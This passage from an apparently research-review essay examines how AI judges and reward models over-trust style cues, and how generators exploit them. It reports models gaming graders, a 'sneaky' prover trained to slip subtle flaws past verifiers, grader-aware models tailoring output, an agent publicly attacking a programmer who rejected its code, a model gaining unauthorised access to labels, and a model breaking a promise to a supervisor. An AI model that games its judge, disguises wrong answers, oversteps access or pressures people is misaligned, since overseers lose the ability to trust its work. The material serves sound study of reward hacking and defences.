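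The two programming rewards show how much the effect of training depends on what the judge checks. Neither rewarded style alone, because a program has to do some of the task correctly to pass even a simple test. But a program can pass the two simplest tests and still fail on harder inputs, and rewarding those two tests barely improved correctness. The other reward required passing all the tests, an average of 34 per problem, which made it much harder for a policy to score well with a wrong program.

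A cue that takes work to produce is therefore safe to reward only if the work is enough to make the answer correct, or if faking the cue is harder than doing the work. Reasoning style often meets neither condition. Rewarding the word "wait" may be meant to make the policy reconsider, but writing the word is much easier than finding a mistake. Even without such a reward, s1.1-32B wrote it often, with little benefit. Rewarding written-out steps is more promising, but the judge still has to check that the steps are valid.

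The effect of training also depends on how often the policy answers correctly. If some of its attempts at a question succeed, training can reward those. If almost none do, the attempts differ mainly in style, and a judge with any stylistic bias will reward those differences instead. The same judge could therefore improve a policy on moderately difficult questions and train it to make wrong answers sound convincing on very hard ones.

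The amount of training also matters, since the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments rose before they fell. Developers can try to stop near the peak, but they can't find it from the judge's score. They need a separate measure of correctness, such as the reference answers Su had.

Another option is to periodically train a new reward model on the policy's latest answers. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining k times over a distance d would add βd ln k to the gold score, because each new model is trained on answers more like those it has to judge. Retraining wouldn't reduce the loss from ordinary noise. They predict this gain from their formula and haven't measured it, and the prediction assumes that α and β stay the same each time. They also warn that their formulas may stop working once policies are capable enough to manipulate a judge deliberately,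 which they thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do.

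## Models that imitate a trusted style on purpose

A model can learn a style that its judge rewards without representing the judge. The model that Su trained against GPT-4o may have added headings only because training reinforced answers that had them. A more capable model might infer which style its judge trusts and adopt it to get a particular answer accepted. This would be harder to defend against, because the model could use the style only for answers that the judge would otherwise reject. Models can imitate a trusted style on purpose when researchers assign them that role, and training can make them more responsive to what they predict a grader will reward. There is much less evidence that they do it unprompted.

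### Habit and choice

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a marker in a test or a monitor in everyday use. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), notes that a model can score well consistently without reasoning about rewards. Here, a model imitates a trusted style "on purpose" if its beliefs about the grader guide its style. It needn't have anything like a human intention or mention the grader in its written reasoning.

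A model that presents its answers carefully out of habit and a model that adapts to its judge can write identical answers as long as the judge's preferences stay the same. If a new judge prefers plain answers, the first model will keep its careful presentation until further training changes the habit, while the second can switch in its next answer. The second model can also present two answers differently to the same judge.

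### Why deliberate imitation is the worst case

The argument depends on the model being able to identify which cue its judge trusts. This is usually easy for a tidy layout or a measured tone, because models are trained on human writing full of advice on how to seem careful and competent. The argument also depends on the cue taking almost no effort to copy, so that Spence's condition fails.

Most of the damage depends on a further assumption, that the model copies the trusted style exactly when the judge would otherwise reject its answer. In the earlier example, the judge accepted the 640 careful answers unread, thoroughly checked the 360 careless ones, and was right 840 times out of 1,000. Now suppose the model can predict which answers the judge will check and can identify its own wrong answers. It leaves its 120 careless correct answers alone because they will pass the check, and rewrites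 the 240 careless wrong ones in the careful style so that they won't be checked. The judge now accepts all 400 wrong answers and checks only 120 correct ones. It is right 600 times, the same as if it had accepted everything unread.

If training had given the generator a habit of writing every answer carefully, the change would have been easier to notice, because the judge would have had no careless answers left to check. Here some careless answers remain, and the share of them that pass the check rises from 33% to 100%. A developer could easily mistake that rise for an improvement in the generator. This is a case of Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial form of Goodhart's law, because the generator exploits the proxy to pursue a goal of its own.

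The weakest assumption is that the model knows which of its answers are wrong. Models often make mistakes without noticing them, and strong models' mistakes tend to be well formed anyway. To imitate a trusted style deliberately, a model must have a reason to give an answer it knows is bad, perhaps because it couldn't do the task but would score well by appearing to have done it. Such answers may be a small share of all wrong answers.

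### One misleading answer among a thousand

Deliberate imitation can be too rare to change an average noticeably. Suppose a model adds one answer to the 1,000 that it has made wrong on purpose and presented carefully. Of the 641 careful answers, 480 (74.9%) are still correct, and the likelihood ratio falls only from 2 to 1.99. A developer who measured the cue would find it worked about as well as before. Yet the cue gives no protection against the added answer, which is careful because the model expected the judge to trust careful answers.

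Sampling is a slow way to find a deliberately misleading answer. If one answer in 1,001 is deliberately misleading, a developer has to check about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one. Those 3,000 would also include about 1,200 ordinary wrong answers, and the misleading one might look much like them.

Average accuracy is a good measure when every error does the same harm. Suppose that accepting a correct answer does 1 unit of good and accepting an ordinary wrong answer does 1 unit of harm. Accepting the original careful answers, 480 correct and 160 wrong, then has a net benefit of 320 units. The added wrong answer cancels that benefit if it does 320 times as much harm as an ordinary error. That could happen if most wrong answers are bugs that users soon notice and the added one is a program that deletes a company's records.

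If one answer in a million is deliberately misleading, it has to do 320,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error to cancel the gain. The argument therefore depends on both how often such answers occur and how much harm they do, and a developer may have no good estimate of either.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, similarly object that developers assess answer-checking models by their average performance, which can hide systematic failures that a generator could exploit. They want the chance of accepting a false claim to stay below a set limit whatever the generator does. Suppose a model's answer is that a conference schedule meets all 20 requirements. An organiser who checks one at random will catch a faulty schedule at least 5% of the time, however convincing the model's defence is. One check gives weak protection, but that protection doesn't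 depend on the model's past answers.

Validation can also fail because the model detects that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues note that a model that serves its grader and one that does what its developers intend can behave identically while they are being graded, so a good score doesn't distinguish them. The full paper describes models that noticed when a prompt contained a conflict between the grader's preference and someone else's. GPT-5.5, for example, treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user.

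### How a feeling of clarity ends an inquiry

A human judge who could check an answer may not do so if it already seems clear. Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, argues that people treat a feeling of clarity as a signal that they have thought enough about something, and confusion as a signal to keep thinking. Nguyen uses "clarity" to mean the feeling that comes with understanding, which can also occur without it. Relying on this feeling is reasonable because nobody has time to investigate every question fully, but anyone who can produce it in others can make them stop before they find the flaws.

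This can mislead even a judge who would ignore style after a thorough check, because the judge never does the check. It is therefore a different failure from giving style too much weight.

Nguyen's account of how to manufacture the feeling starts from real understanding, which lets people sort new cases easily, see how facts connect and explain them to others. A manipulator therefore offers ideas that produce the same sense of ease. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which explain almost any event with a single story, and numerical rankings such as the Human Development Index, which reduces a country's quality of life to one score.

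A manipulative model has two advantages. Its imitation has to last only until people stop looking, so a superficial one is enough if nobody examines it closely. The model also doesn't have to be accurate, so it can shape an explanation purely for its appeal.

Spence's condition may even be reversed when an author doesn't have to be accurate. In his example, the signal was easier for abler workers to acquire. Clarity may be harder for an honest author to achieve, because an honest explanation has to include the awkward exceptions, while a misleading proof can skip the difficult case. This applies mainly when the truth is complicated, since the correct explanation of a simple problem may well be the clearest one.

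Reber and Unkelbach reported that people can relearn such a cue when they see it fail, so Nguyen expects manipulators to do best where failures are hard to see. People notice a bad theory of bridge-building when bridges fall down, but a layperson may never discover a mistake about morality or a specialised science. Many uses of a verifier are closer to these hard-to-see cases, because there is little need for a verifier when the right answer is already available.

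Nguyen considers it plausible that clarity leads people to stop inquiring, but says the hypothesis needs more testing. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment don't quite fit this hypothesis, because the trained model's arguments seem to have misled them while they were still checking.

Clarity can also mislead when nobody intends it to. Nguyen, drawing on the philosopher A. W. Eaton, counts an effect as part of a thing's function if people keep reproducing the thing because of that effect. By that standard, if training has spread a style because it persuades judges, persuading them is part of the style's function, whether or not the model represents a judge.

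### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to deceive a verifier, aiming to make the verifier resistant to deliberate deception. The OpenAI team used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems. They had found that training a model only to reach correct answers made its solutions hard to follow. People given 45 seconds per solution judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than those the model wrote before this training.

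The game has a verifier and a prover, which is another name for the generator. The prover was a single model with two roles, set by its instructions. In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it was instructed to include a subtle flaw and rewarded for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. The verifier was much smaller, with about a thousandth of the prover's compute in the main experiment.

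In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds. They then trained the prover against that verifier by reinforcement learning. Both models started afresh each round, so only the verifier's training examples carried over.

The sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing wrong solutions. The researchers also attacked the verifiers with new provers that had only the sneaky role. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4.

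The sneaky solutions that still succeeded had fewer obvious mistakes. In a problem from a later round, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution correctly adds the areas, gives the reason for rounding up to whole gallons and splits the bill evenly. But it gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

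In the main human study, 75 people made about 16,000 judgments. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, those solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and much more often correct. People became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, but that result comes from a pilot study. Its ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result.

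Kirchner and colleagues also warn that a verifier may learn which prover wrote a solution instead of whether it is right. Suppose each prover wrote half of the training solutions, and that 90% of the helpful prover's solutions are correct and 95% of the sneaky prover's are wrong. A verifier that judged solutions only by recognising the prover's style would be right 92.5% of the time, but it would accept any wrong solution written in the helpful prover's style.

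To test for this risk, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to tell the helpful role's solutions from the sneaky role's. It did so almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but stayed close to chance in the last. The reward in these runs penalised any solution that the verifier scored below average, so both roles had to write in a way the verifier trusted. A second reward gave priority to being correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one. With that reward, the roles stayed easy to tell apart, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the difference in style held the verifier back, but they didn't test this separately.

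Training a verifier on examples of deception may help only when the deceptive answers look like honest ones. Otherwise, the verifier may just learn to recognise the particular deceivers in its training data.

### Later versions of the game

The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax. They suggested training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite the solutions. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this with small, older models in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Their solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly. After a "translator" model rewrote its solutions to be easier to check, 56.9% were still correct, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original method. They note that the original method may have done badly partly because its prover couldn't reason before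 writing its proof. They ran no tests with people, so it isn't clear how much easier the rewritten solutions were to check.

A translator trained only to convince could make the solver's mistakes more persuasive, so Kim and Lee penalised it for making a wrong answer more convincing than average. They needed the correct answers to do this.

Zhang and colleagues had models question each other instead of training them together. In two stress tests, they told one model to defend a wrong answer while another challenged it, and the challenger rejected most of the wrong answers in both. But two tests can't cover every strategy a generator might adopt, so this result doesn't establish the kind of limit Zhang and colleagues ask for.

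### Training that teaches a model to serve the grader

Kirchner and colleagues assigned the sneaky role. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, asked whether capability training makes models attend to their graders even when no one assigns them such a role.

They first had to change what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader rewarded single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. A second copy learned the reverse. Python treats the two kinds of mark alike, so the choice is purely one of style. The measure is

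grader gap = how often the first copy uses single marks − how often the second copy does

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the leadership's. Setting the two preferences against each other matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might attribute it to everyone else.

The researchers applied this method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, and averaged the results over three style choices and 14 coding tests. The gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, whether the grader was compared with users, the leadership or an invented European law. The gaps between those three changed much less.

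They found a similar change in honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then needed that tool to finish the task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task seems to have changed little, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty made the model break its promise much less often.

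Training a model to cheat on coding tests also made it more responsive to the grader. The average grader gap for one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one such model, based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in another, based on Kimi K2.5.

These results support part of the argument about deliberate imitation. A model can fit its style to what it believes about its judge, and training can strengthen this tendency. But the style tests didn't examine whether a model would use a trusted style for an answer it knew to be wrong. Højmark and colleagues also studied only one training run from start to finish and used mostly short, simple tasks.

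### Constructed and natural evidence

A sceptic can say that researchers built the behaviour into these experiments. Kirchner and colleagues told the prover to mislead, and Højmark and colleagues planted the beliefs. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model that exploits the biases of reward models and conceals that it does so, but it was built to test auditors. Anthropic (2026) likewise says its findings on misaligned agents came from actively looking under controlled conditions. In the real-world incident it mentions, an agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code, to make him reconsider. This put pressure on the person judging its code but didn't imitate a trusted style.

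The sceptic is right that such experiments show what models can do without showing how often they do it. The rare-case argument depends on that frequency as well as on how much harm each case does.

Some evidence comes from models that nobody had set up to mislead. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their output to it. A monitor of that model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. In the closest case, Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then deliberately altered its submission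 with a possible checker in mind, though this concerned a score rather than a writing style.

Stronger natural evidence would have to show that a model had reason to think its answer was wrong, for example because it had seen its own program fail, and that its style depended on who or what would judge the answer. Suppose a model carefully presents 80% of the answers it has reason to think are right and 40% of those it has reason to think are wrong when an automatic test will mark them. If a person will read the answers instead and only the second figure rises, to 80%, the model is probably using presentation to cover its errors. If both figures rise, it may be writing more considerately for people. Records of ordinary use could supply this comparison if people and automatic tests judged answers to similar questions.

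Until someone makes such a comparison, the shortage of natural cases is only weak evidence that they don't occur, because when an imitation succeeds, the judge accepts the answer, and people seldom recheck answers they have accepted.

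## Whether a judge can use style without being exploited

A single cue can be both informative and easy to fake. Longer answers may be correct more often because they include working, but padding also makes an answer longer. A judge that gave credit for working but not for padding would keep the benefit described in the evidential view and avoid the risk described in the incentive view. Researchers have tried several ways to separate the two. Most of these methods make a judge depend less on a particular cue, but some also discard useful information, and training against the corrected judge can lead a model to exploit another cue.

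### Adjusting rankings for style

Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how the site adjusts this ranking for style. The usual method gives each model a strength, β, and chooses the strengths that best predict the votes. Style control adds a term for length:

log-odds that A beats B = β(A) − β(B) + γz

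Here z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, and γ measures how much length influences the votes. Similar terms cover headers, bold text and lists. Suppose model A's answer has 600 tokens and model B's has 200, so z is 0.5. If γ is 1 and the two models are equally strong, A will win 62% of such votes, and the adjusted ranking excludes that advantage.

Length had much more influence than formatting. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

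The adjustment can also remove credit that a model deserves. Li and colleagues acknowledge that written-out reasoning may make an answer both longer and better, in which case the regression attributes some of the improvement to length. The regression adjusts only for features that someone has thought to include. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emoji and sentiment in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* after noticing that newer models wrote more emotionally. They similarly warn that a positive tone may go with better answers. Because the method predicts votes, it can't show whether the preferred answers were correct.

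### Training on separated pairs

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes CROME, which trains a reward model on two extra kinds of pairs of answers. For the first kind, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. For the second kind, the researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question. In one example, two summaries of the themes of a seventeenth-century play accompany a question about how two standards for connecting electronic devices differ. Neither summary answers the question, so the reward model learns to score them equally, whatever their style.

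This method doesn't require anyone to list the style cues in advance, but it separates style from quality imperfectly. A rewrite can change the style along with the intended quality. From the unrelated questions, the model learns to ignore style only when both answers are useless, so it has to generalise to answers that address the question.

A reward model trained with CROME seems fairly good at using style without being exploited. When the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one, it chose correctly 83.2% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a model trained on the original data alone. On RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 65.3% on factual questions but fell from 63.9% to 61.8% on mathematics and from 33.8% to 31.9% on following precise instructions.

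The researchers also used the reward models to train policies. The policy trained with CROME wrote answers only about 4% shorter than the one trained with the ordinary reward model, but its length-adjusted win rate was 59.9%, compared with 52.4%. ODIN, a rival method that learns separate scores for length and quality, roughly halved the length of the answers, but its length-adjusted win rate was only 41.5%. ODIN may have discarded something useful along with the length, although the methods differ in other ways too.

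Another approach is to train judges on wrong answers that have an attractive style. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the rejected answers features such as confident wording or citations, and reports that this reduces bias while largely preserving judges' general ability. But if the style appears mainly in rejected answers, a judge may learn to treat it as a sign of error. The repair in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* overcorrected for lists in a similar way.

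### Editing a judge's internal representations

A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, before giving it a score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, remove a style cue from these numbers without retraining the model. To find the direction that represents hedging, for example, they compare answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" with the same answers stated directly. The difference between the two average representations, scaled to length 1, is the direction p. They then replace each representation h with

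h − α(p · h)p

where α sets how much of the cue to remove. At α = 1, the edited representation contains nothing in that direction.

Before the edit, the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged. The edit reduced this drop in all five and left their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 unchanged at 70.1%. A similar edit for length lowered that average to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to grade-school mathematics problems, the length edit raised average accuracy slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

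Defenders of the evidential view would object that removing a cue can also remove real information about correctness. Fein and colleagues measured this for stated confidence. They added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and recorded which level each reward model preferred. They then calculated the correlation between the preferred level and correctness, which should be high if a model favours confidence only when it is justified. These are the results for the three larger models that began with some useful information:

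| Reward model | No edit | Half removed (α = 0.5) | Fully removed (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 |

Full removal destroyed most of the information in the first two models but doubled the correlation in the third. Removing half was safe for all three. The objection is right about full removal in some models, but a smaller correction can keep the information and reduce the bias. A developer needs answers of known correctness to find how much to remove.

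Fein and colleagues could not separate every cue in this way. Reward models often favoured answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion. Edits that reduced this also made the models less likely to favour answers that agreed with correct suggestions, or had other drawbacks. All five reward models also favoured or penalised the writing styles of particular language models, a bias the researchers consider too entangled with content for such a simple edit.

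### Reweighting the training data

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues changed how much each training example counted without changing the examples themselves. They estimated how giving each pair of answers more weight would affect the reward model's errors on RM-Bench. They then retrained the model with weights calculated to make it worse at the easy comparisons, where style favours the correct answer, and better at the hard ones, where style favours the wrong answer.

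The simplest version gained about as much on hard comparisons as it lost on easy ones. A more detailed version, with separate targets for subjects such as code and mathematics, gained 10.2 points on hard comparisons and lost 5.6 on easy ones. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 1.7 points, but the targets also came from RM-Bench. On RewardBench 2, a more independent test, accuracy fell by 4.3 points.

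One advantage of reweighting is that developers can inspect the weight given to each example. The researchers traced one side effect, worse performance on some safety questions, to a small group of training pairs. They also found that weights calculated with a 9-billion-parameter model worked in smaller and larger models from the same family, and partly in a model from another family, so developers may not need to recalculate them for every new judge.

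### Hiding the author and reasoning first

A developer can easily hide an author's name from the judge, but then the judge can't use the author's track record, which can be more reliable than a weak check of the content. Hiding the name is a better choice when the judge can check the content well, or when the track record comes from different kinds of questions.

Removing the author's name from an answer doesn't hide the author's style. In Mahbub and Feng's experiment, small edits to a judge's own answer reduced its self-preference, but having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer increased it. Paraphrasing can also repair a mistake or introduce one, so it doesn't reliably remove style while keeping content.

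Asking a judge to reason before its verdict doesn't remove the style from the answers, but it gives the judge more to base the verdict on. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small Qwen3 models. When the researchers padded the wrong answer, the 4-billion-parameter model kept its original verdict 73.9% of the time without reasoning and 83.5% with it. When they attached names such as "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert" to answers, reasoning raised consistency only from 91.2% to 93.2%, and lowered it slightly on the hardest chat questions.

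A judge can consistently give a wrong verdict, but the model's accuracy on reasoning questions also rose, from 77.1% to 96.1%, with about two and a half times the computation. The judge probably relied less on style because it could work out more of the content. The extra computation helps less when the judge can't solve the problem, and researchers disagree about whether it reduces a judge's preference for its own answers.

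### Checks that run as code

A program that tests an answer gives the same verdict however persuasive the prose is, as long as it tests the right thing. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had language models write such programs. The system starts with GPT-4.1's answers to a set of tasks, labelled right or wrong, and writes small Python functions meant to accept the right answers. It then revises the functions over 20 steps based on their errors. The final sets contain one to six functions each.

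To test whether the checks would work with a new generator, the researchers applied them unchanged to answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These are the F1 scores for some of the sets:

| Task and model that wrote the checks | GPT-4.1's answers | Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, GPT-5.4 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
| Following instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 | 79.5 |
| Calling software functions, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4 | 74.3 |
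| Calling software functions, GPT-5.4 | 85.1 | 49.7 |

The first two sets lost little, but the last one became nearly useless. Several other sets scored exactly 49.7 on the same answers, which suggests that they all gave nearly every answer the same verdict. A check that works well on one generator can therefore fail on another with the same code.

A check can also rely on presentation even when it runs as code. Checks of format or structure were the most common kind before the revisions and became more common afterwards. They make sense for tasks that specify a format, but on other tasks a wrong answer can pass a check for neat layout as easily as a right one. The revisions also added more checks of consistency and logic, which are harder to pass without doing some of the work the task requires.

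### Why pressure moves to another cue

A correction can succeed at reducing one bias and still leave the generator worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment that trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a strong reward model, with a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × number of tokens / 100

The researchers ran the training four times at each of three penalties: λ = 0, 4 and 8. These are the average results without a penalty and with the largest one:

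| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who looked only at length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty didn't affect confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes.

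Reward models tend to score direct answers higher than hedged ones. Under a length penalty, deleting "I'm not sure, but" also raises the score by making the answer shorter. However, the experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the fall in accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04, and the shorter answers may have left out steps that had helped the model reach the right answer.

The paper also gives a mathematical model of the mechanism. Suppose the reward adds together length, a second style cue and correctness, and a penalty of strength k keeps the policy near its starting point. If these features are normally distributed in the policy's answers, removing length from the reward changes the outcome of training by

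change in second cue = −covariance(length, second cue) / k

change in correctness = −covariance(length, correctness) / k

Removing the reward for length makes the policy more confident if its longer answers tend to be less confident. It also makes the policy less accurate if its longer answers are more often correct.

These covariances depend on the answers the policy writes. But developers usually test a correction on a fixed collection of answers, often from other models, where length may be unrelated to either feature. The researchers prove that the same reward model and correction can have the same test results and still lead to any of four outcomes, depending on the policy:

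| The policy's longer answers | Correctness after removing length | Second cue |
|---|---|---|
| Are less often correct | Rises | Unchanged |
| Are less often correct and have more of the second cue | Rises | Falls |
| Are more often correct and have more of the second cue | Falls | Falls |
| Are more often correct | Falls | Unchanged |

A developer can't tell these cases apart using any score calculated from the fixed collection, even one that uses the correct answers. The developer has to look at what the policy writes after optimization.

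The researchers also retested a published correction that estimates how reward varies with length across a whole dataset and subtracts the trend. It reduced the average correlation between length and reward across the dataset from 0.316 to 0.037, but left a length bias among answers to the same question, which are the answers best-of-N selection compares. On a set of general requests, all four of the stronger reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three had a stronger length bias than before. On grade-school mathematics, all five models favoured longer answers. Selection with the corrected models gave better answers in some cases and worse ones in others. With one model, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points.

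Suppose a judge gives 1 point to both answers to an easy question, which are 100 and 200 words long, and 5 points to both answers to a hard question, which are 500 and 600 words long. The judge has no length bias within either question, but across all four answers the score rises by about 0.94 for every 100 words. Subtracting that trend makes the judge prefer the shorter answer to each question.

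The paper surveys 30 published methods for reducing such biases and finds that none was published with enough evidence to rule out a shift to another cue. Some may still have worked. Studies of twelve of them reported better answers after optimization but didn't measure which other cues had changed.

### How much pressure each use creates

Style does the least damage when a judge uses it to choose what to check. In the example of 1,000 answers, a judge with time for 360 thorough checks was right about 840 times if it checked the careless answers and accepted the rest. Suppose that authors again switch a share m of the 240 careless wrong answers to careful presentation, and that the judge spends any spare checks on careful answers chosen at random. These are the numbers of right verdicts:

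| m | Accept only careful answers | Check careless answers first | Check 360 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 840 | 744 |
| 1/2 | 600 | 764 | 744 |
| 2/3 | 560 | 744 | 744 |
| 1 | 480 | 709 | 744 |

Accepting only careful answers stops helping at m = 1/2, but checking careless answers first helps until m = 2/3. At m = 1, checking careless answers first gives 35 fewer right verdicts than checking at random, while accepting only careful answers gives 120 fewer than accepting everything. Using style to choose which answers to check first supports the evidential view even when some authors adapt, provided that the judge still checks some careful answers.

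The evidential view is right for a one-off verdict on existing answers if the writers had no reason to tailor them to this judge and the judge can't check much of the content. But a rejected job applicant or student may apply again and tell others what the judge seemed to want. Once that happens, the incentive view is a better guide. In this example, the choice between the two views hardly matters if the judge can catch more than half of the wrong answers.

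Selecting among samples is more demanding, because picking the highest-scoring answer exposes the judge's mistakes more often as the number of samples grows. Using style here is compatible with both the evidential view and the incentive view, because the generator doesn't change. But the likelihood ratio has to come from answers to the same question, where cues such as hedging are usually weaker. It is safer to check the content first and use style only to choose between answers that pass. If the developer then trains the generator on the selected answers, the selection becomes a training reward.

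A style cue is most likely to be exploited when it is part of a training reward, because the generator can learn to produce it in every answer. The incentive view and the content-only view both imply that style should be left out of the reward, and the experiments on training support this. But removing the effects of length or formatting isn't enough, since the reward model may still favour confidence or agreement with the user. Rewarding programs for passing a large set of tests, as Wen and colleagues did, is safer.

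### Auditing a cue

An audit starts by labeling fresh answers from the current generator and recalculating the likelihood ratio. In the running example, 250 answers would include about 100 wrong ones. If 40% of those are carefully presented, the standard error of that share is about 5 percentage points. An audit of this size would easily detect a rise to 70%, the level at which accepting only careful answers stops helping, but could miss a rise to 45%. It would also probably miss a rare, deliberately misleading answer.

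The developer should repeat the measurement with generators from other families. If the judge will select among samples, the developer should also repeat it separately for answers to the same question. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing a corrected reward model with at least two starting policies, using best-of-N selection or a short training run. The test should measure correctness, length, confidence and agreement with the user, and a judge independent of the reward model should assess the results.

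Pairs of answers that differ only in style show how much a judge relies on a stylistic cue, whereas fresh labels show how informative the cue is. Zhou, Huang and colleagues add a style to the worse answer and count only the cases in which the judge originally chose correctly, so that ordinary mistakes don't look like bias. A developer should also add the style to the better answer, to catch a judge that has learned to penalise it. If the labels give a likelihood ratio of 2 and the judge behaves as though it were 10, the judge should rely on the cue less, but removing the cue entirely would be a mistake unless authors are likely to adapt their style to the judge.

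The developer can test whether a correction goes too far by applying it at several strengths and measuring correctness after optimization each time. If a weaker correction improves correctness and the full one lowers it, the full correction was too strong. If every strength lowers correctness, the cue probably provided useful information.

The developer should also compare the spread of scores before and after the correction. Halving every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as doubling the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The corrected reward model can therefore produce a different policy even if its benchmark accuracy is the same.
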